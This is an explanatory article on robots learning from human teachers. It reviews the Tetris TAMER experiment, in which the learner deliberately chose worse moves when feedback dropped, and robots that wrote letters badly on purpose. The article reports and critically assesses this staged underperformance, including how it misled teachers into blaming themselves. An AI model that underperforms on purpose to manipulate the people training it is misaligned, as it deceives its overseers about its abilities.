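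Some questions are also harder to answer than others. A robot that always asks about whatever it is least sure of, which is the standard approach, may jump from one subject to another. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that this can slow teachers down or lead them to make more mistakes. They designed a strategy that reduces the teacher's workload by choosing questions based partly on how each follows from the last. In a study with 26 people and a Nao robot, they compared this strategy with the standard approach and with a mixture of the two. They found the mixture a good compromise between the robot's learning and the teacher's workload. Racca's dissertation, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), includes this study and describes effects on teachers' workload, error rates and response times.

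Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot learning where things belong in a house has just asked about a fork. It is completely unsure where a spanner goes and 80% sure where a spoon goes. If it asks about the spanner next, the change of subject makes the teacher answer wrongly 20% of the time, so the answer provides 0.28 bits of information. If it asks about the spoon, the teacher is already thinking about cutlery and always answers correctly, so the answer provides 0.72 bits.

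## What happens when the learner behaves worse as feedback drops?

A learner can also draw a teacher back without asking, by making a mistake that the teacher will want to correct. In 2012, Knox and colleagues tested a Tetris learner that chose worse placements whenever its teacher's feedback dropped. They expected the bad moves to train the teacher to respond more often, which would give the learner more examples and help it play better.

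The learners ended up playing worse. Whether they received more feedback is much less clear than later papers suggest.

### Ordinary, reactive and matched learners

The experiment appeared in the same article as the one comparing teachers with critics, but this time everybody knew they were teaching. Knox and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups:

- The ordinary group (19 people) trained a standard TAMER learner, which always made the placement with the highest predicted feedback.
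- The reactive group (30 people) trained a learner that made worse placements when its own teacher's feedback dropped.
- The matched group (30 people) trained a learner that also made worse placements, but on a schedule copied from someone in the reactive group.

Suppose Ana, in the reactive group, stops giving feedback at step 200 and her learner starts choosing worse placements. Ben is matched with Ana, so his learner also gets worse at step 200, even if he has responded to every piece so far. He can't prevent the bad moves by giving more feedback.

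The matched group controls for the fact that bad moves give any teacher more to correct. Ana might press more keys than someone with an ordinary learner just because she sees more mistakes. Ben sees mistakes on the same schedule, so if Ana gives more feedback than Ben, the link between her silence and the bad moves must matter too. Knox and colleagues expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and the ordinary group the least, and the learners' scores to follow the same order.

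### From a missed key press to a bad move

How badly the learner played depended on the running feedback rate, which is the sum for steps with feedback (a) divided by the sum for all steps (b), with a multiplier of 0.2:

| Step | Teacher's response | a | b | Estimate (a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Feedback | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | Silence | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 4 | Silence | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
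| 5 | Feedback | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

A single key press restores most of the estimate, even after two silences.

The learner ranked every possible placement by predicted feedback and picked out five candidates: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the one in the middle and the worst. A T-shaped piece can go in 34 places on a standard board, so the candidates would be roughly the 1st, 2nd, 9th, 17th and 34th. The learner then chose among the five at random, with odds that generally favoured the lower-ranked placements more as the estimate fell.

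Under this rule, a satisfied teacher who stays silent has the same effect as an absent one. People were instructed to press a key if they felt it was necessary, so someone who silently approved of two good placements in a row was following the instructions but still triggered bad moves. For a teacher who responds to every second placement, the estimate swings between 0.83 and 0.17 from one piece to the next. A designer could make the estimate steadier by raising the multiplier. At 0.95, a teacher who had long been responding to every placement would have to miss 14 in a row before the estimate fell below a half.

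### No overall rise in feedback

Across all participants, Knox and colleagues found no significant differences in feedback rate between the groups. The ordinary group's learners played better than the reactive group's (p = 0.015) and the matched group's (p = 0.024). Scores in the reactive and matched groups did not differ significantly.

The lower scores reflect what the learners had learned, because the researchers switched off the deliberate mistakes for the tests. Every learner then made the placement it rated highest.

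The exclusions make the lack of an increase more striking. The researchers left out nine people for giving hardly any feedback, of whom one had an ordinary learner, three had a reactive one and five had a matched one. Removing more of these people from the reactive and matched groups should have raised those groups' average feedback, yet their rates were still not significantly higher. The researchers also left out six people who had trained for too few steps, four of them in the matched group. These numbers are too small to show that uncontrollable mistakes drive people away, but a designer should check whether they do.

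### More feedback from successful teachers?

Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose learners consistently cleared more than ten lines a game. They reasoned that a deliberate mistake only looks like a mistake if the learner normally plays well. Ten lines was a natural dividing point because, in the ninth round of tests, 23 learners cleared at most one line, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20. When the researchers excluded one member of a matched pair, they excluded the other too. They also ignored the first two blocks of training. That left 10 people in the reactive group, 16 in the ordinary group and 10 in the matched group.

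In this subset, feedback rates followed the order the researchers had predicted. But the difference between the reactive and ordinary groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and it also fell just short of significance in a second test that makes fewer assumptions.

The way the researchers chose the subset could have produced this pattern even if the bad moves changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people in every group respond to 90% of placements and half to 60%. An ordinary learner does well with either half, so everyone stays in the subset and the average is 75%. A learner that makes deliberate mistakes does well only with the people who respond more, so the others are excluded and the average is 90%.

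The filter removed far more people from the groups with deliberate mistakes. Sixteen of the 19 ordinary learners passed (84%), but only 10 of the 30 matched pairs did. Each of the other 20 pairs contained at least one failure, so at most 40 of the 60 paired learners (67%) succeeded.

Selection could even explain why the reactive teachers gave more feedback than their matched partners. Ana's feedback rate controls how badly both learners behave, so both have a good chance of passing if she responds to nearly everything and a worse one if she often goes quiet. Ben's feedback affects only his own learner. The surviving pairs would therefore tend to include Anas who gave unusually frequent feedback and Bens whose rates were closer to typical.

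Knox and colleagues expected a larger sample to quickly make the difference significant. It might, but it would have the same bias if it were filtered in the same way. A better test would use everyone's data and check whether each person becomes more likely to respond right after a deliberate mistake.

Accounts of the experiment often leave out the restriction to successful teachers. Knox and colleagues state in their introduction that linking bad moves to feedback made feedback more frequent overall. They also describe the experiment as the first to show that misbehaviour causes teachers to pay more attention, whereas classroom studies had found only a correlation. Li and colleagues (2015), including Knox, repeat that the method draws more feedback but add that the learners performed worse. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) cites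 the experiment as evidence that a learner's mistakes can encourage more feedback. The full results don't support such a general claim.

### Why did the learners play worse?

Feedback rates were similar across the full groups, so something other than the amount of feedback must explain the worse play. Knox and colleagues suggest either the examples were less useful or the teachers' feedback was worse.

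Under TAMER's update rule, feedback on a bad move can be useless as a training example. Suppose a learner predicts −1 for its lowest-ranked placement, makes it anyway, and the teacher presses "bad" once (−1). The error is −1 − (−1) = 0, so the learner learns nothing. If it instead makes its top-ranked placement, which it rates at +1.2, just above another at +1.1, and the teacher presses "bad", the error is −1 − 1.2 = −2.2, and the learner will probably choose differently next time. Feedback on terrible placements mostly confirms what the learner already predicts, so it is less likely to change what the learner does than feedback on the best few.

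Examples of terrible placements can also do harm. The Tetris learner uses the same 46 weights for every placement, so changing them to predict terrible placements more accurately may make its predictions for good ones less accurate.

The other explanation is that the bad moves impaired people's judgement, which could happen with or without frustration. In the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people praised a detour if the dog had been doing worse before. A Tetris teacher who has just watched several awful placements might likewise praise a mediocre one, and the learner would then rate that placement too highly.

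Simulations show that worse feedback could cancel any benefit from having more of it. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a simulated teacher advised a learner and how often the advice was right. When the advice was poor, giving more of it slightly reduced the learner's reward. Even good feedback may not always help when there is more of it. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes some experiments in which frequent correction helped, especially on complex tasks, and others in which a lot of feedback delayed learning.

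Knox and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two explanations. Researchers would keep every placement that a teacher had rated, replace the teacher's rating with one from a fixed formula, and train new learners on the altered records. If those trained on the reactive group's records still played worse, the placements would explain the gap. If the gap disappeared, the teachers' ratings would explain it. Knox and colleagues did not report running this test.

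A fair test needs a formula that the learner can only approximate, as with a real person's judgement. If the formula were a weighted sum of the same 46 features that the learner uses, the learner could in principle recover it exactly from any 46 sufficiently varied examples, including terrible placements. The gap would then disappear even if the examples had caused it.

### Robots that write badly on purpose

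Later researchers have used deliberate mistakes to keep children involved, though without linking the mistakes to a drop in feedback. In the CoWriter project, a child teaches a Nao robot to write. The robot moves its hand in the air while a tablet displays a badly formed letter, and the child writes a better one on the same tablet. Jacq, Lemaignan and colleagues argue in *Building Successful Long Child-Robot Interactions in a Learning Context* that the robot must improve at the right speed. If it learns too fast, the child has nothing left to teach, and if it learns too slowly, the child may stop believing they can help.

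In most of their sessions, the robot's next attempt was halfway between its last one and the child's example. If the child draws the same shape each time, the robot's error falls to 50% of its starting value after one example, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. A designer could make the robot improve more slowly by moving each attempt a smaller fraction of the way toward the example.

*Learning by Teaching a Robot* (Lemaignan, Jacq and colleagues, 2016) reports that children kept teaching for a long time. One boy, Vincent, gave the robot 23 examples in the first of four weekly sessions, then 34, 52 and 46. In a clinic, eight children with handwriting difficulties gave an average of 42 examples per hour-long session. In 9 of 14 sessions at a school, children continued giving examples after reaching the final stage of the activity.

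None of these studies had a control group, so they can't show that the staged mistakes kept the children going. Vincent's task also grew from single letters to a whole message, and he had a story about a second robot on a secret mission. In all the studies, adults encouraged the children and suggested what to try next.

The children in the clinic could also press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button whenever they liked. They gave 99 thumbs up and 33 thumbs down, roughly one press for every six written examples. For five of the eight children, the presses correlated significantly but weakly with the robot's progress (0.20 to 0.31). One of the other three was rating how nice the robot was. A robot that learned only from the buttons would have received little useful feedback, even though the children were working hard to teach it.

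*Do Children Perceive Whether a Robotic Peer is Learning or Not?* (Chandra, Paradeda and colleagues, 2018) did include a comparison group. Twenty-five children aged seven to nine each taught a robot in four sessions. For 13 of them, the robot's writing improved and its made-up school grade rose from 2 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. For the other 12, the writing stayed bad and the grade stayed at 2.

Nobody quit, and 92% of each group said they would like to teach the robot again. But ratings this high leave little room for a difference between the groups, and the amount of teaching couldn't vary because every child corrected 16 letters per session. Three quarters of the children whose robot never improved still gave it high marks for improvement, although they all knew its grades hadn't changed. The children's own writing improved more if their robot improved (p = 0.035). Chandra and colleagues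 suspect that the children whose robot didn't improve put in less effort, but they didn't measure effort. In a 2020 article, *Children Teach Handwriting to a Social Robot with Different Learning Competencies*, they add a second study and again conclude that children learned with a robot that showed progress.

A robot that is really learning makes mistakes without being programmed to. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues put TAMER robots in a primary school classroom. Each robot guessed the answers to a French quiz, and a child told it whether each answer was right or wrong. In two experiments with 58 children, those who taught a robot remembered more than those who practised alone on a tablet, especially for grammar.

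But a real beginner may soon stop making mistakes. The vocabulary quiz had five words with three possible answers each. If the child always judges correctly and the robot never repeats an answer marked wrong, the robot makes one mistake per word on average, or five in total. After that, the child can only confirm correct answers. A designer could then add new words, so that the robot really has more to learn.

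### Broken dishes and false impressions

A bad Tetris placement or a badly drawn letter on a tablet does almost no harm, but a household robot that deliberately chose its worst action might break a plate or hurt someone. A teacher who has stopped responding may also have left the room. With nobody there to press a key, the running estimate would stay near zero and the robot would go on behaving badly until somebody came back. Faulkner and colleagues' attention-based method instead restricts an unwatched robot to actions that people have approved.

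A safer version would first check that someone is present, then choose from a list of harmless mistakes, such as putting a spoon in the fork compartment. It would also need a limit on how many mistakes to make before giving up.

Deliberate mistakes can also mislead teachers about what a robot has learned. Knox's thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*, says the Tetris learner would "intentionally misbehave at specific times". The teacher cannot tell an intentional bad move from a genuine mistake, and may conclude that earlier lessons have failed and repeat them, or take the blame. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), four of 11 people who had taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey partly blamed its mistakes on their own demonstrations. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) also found that some people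 took responsibility for a robot's errors, while others showed frustration.

Telling teachers about the rule in advance would remove the deception but not the pressure, because an owner would still have to keep praising the robot to stop it from putting things in the wrong place. The case for staged mistakes is stronger in a classroom, where the child is meant to benefit from correcting them, but the long-term effects are uncertain there too. Vincent cried at the last session and wrote to the robot for months afterwards, and Lemaignan and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about what it means for a child to commit to helping a robot.

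Knox and colleagues were wary of using the technique freely. They called deceiving teachers to improve performance "ethically questionable" and argued that designers should consider whether extra training is worth the person's effort. They suggested, among other things, that a learner should seek a person's attention only when it lacks confidence in its decisions. They also cited earlier work by Nicolescu and Matarić, whose robot repeated a failed action until someone noticed that it needed help. That robot also got attention by visibly failing, but its failure was real, so it didn't mislead its teacher.
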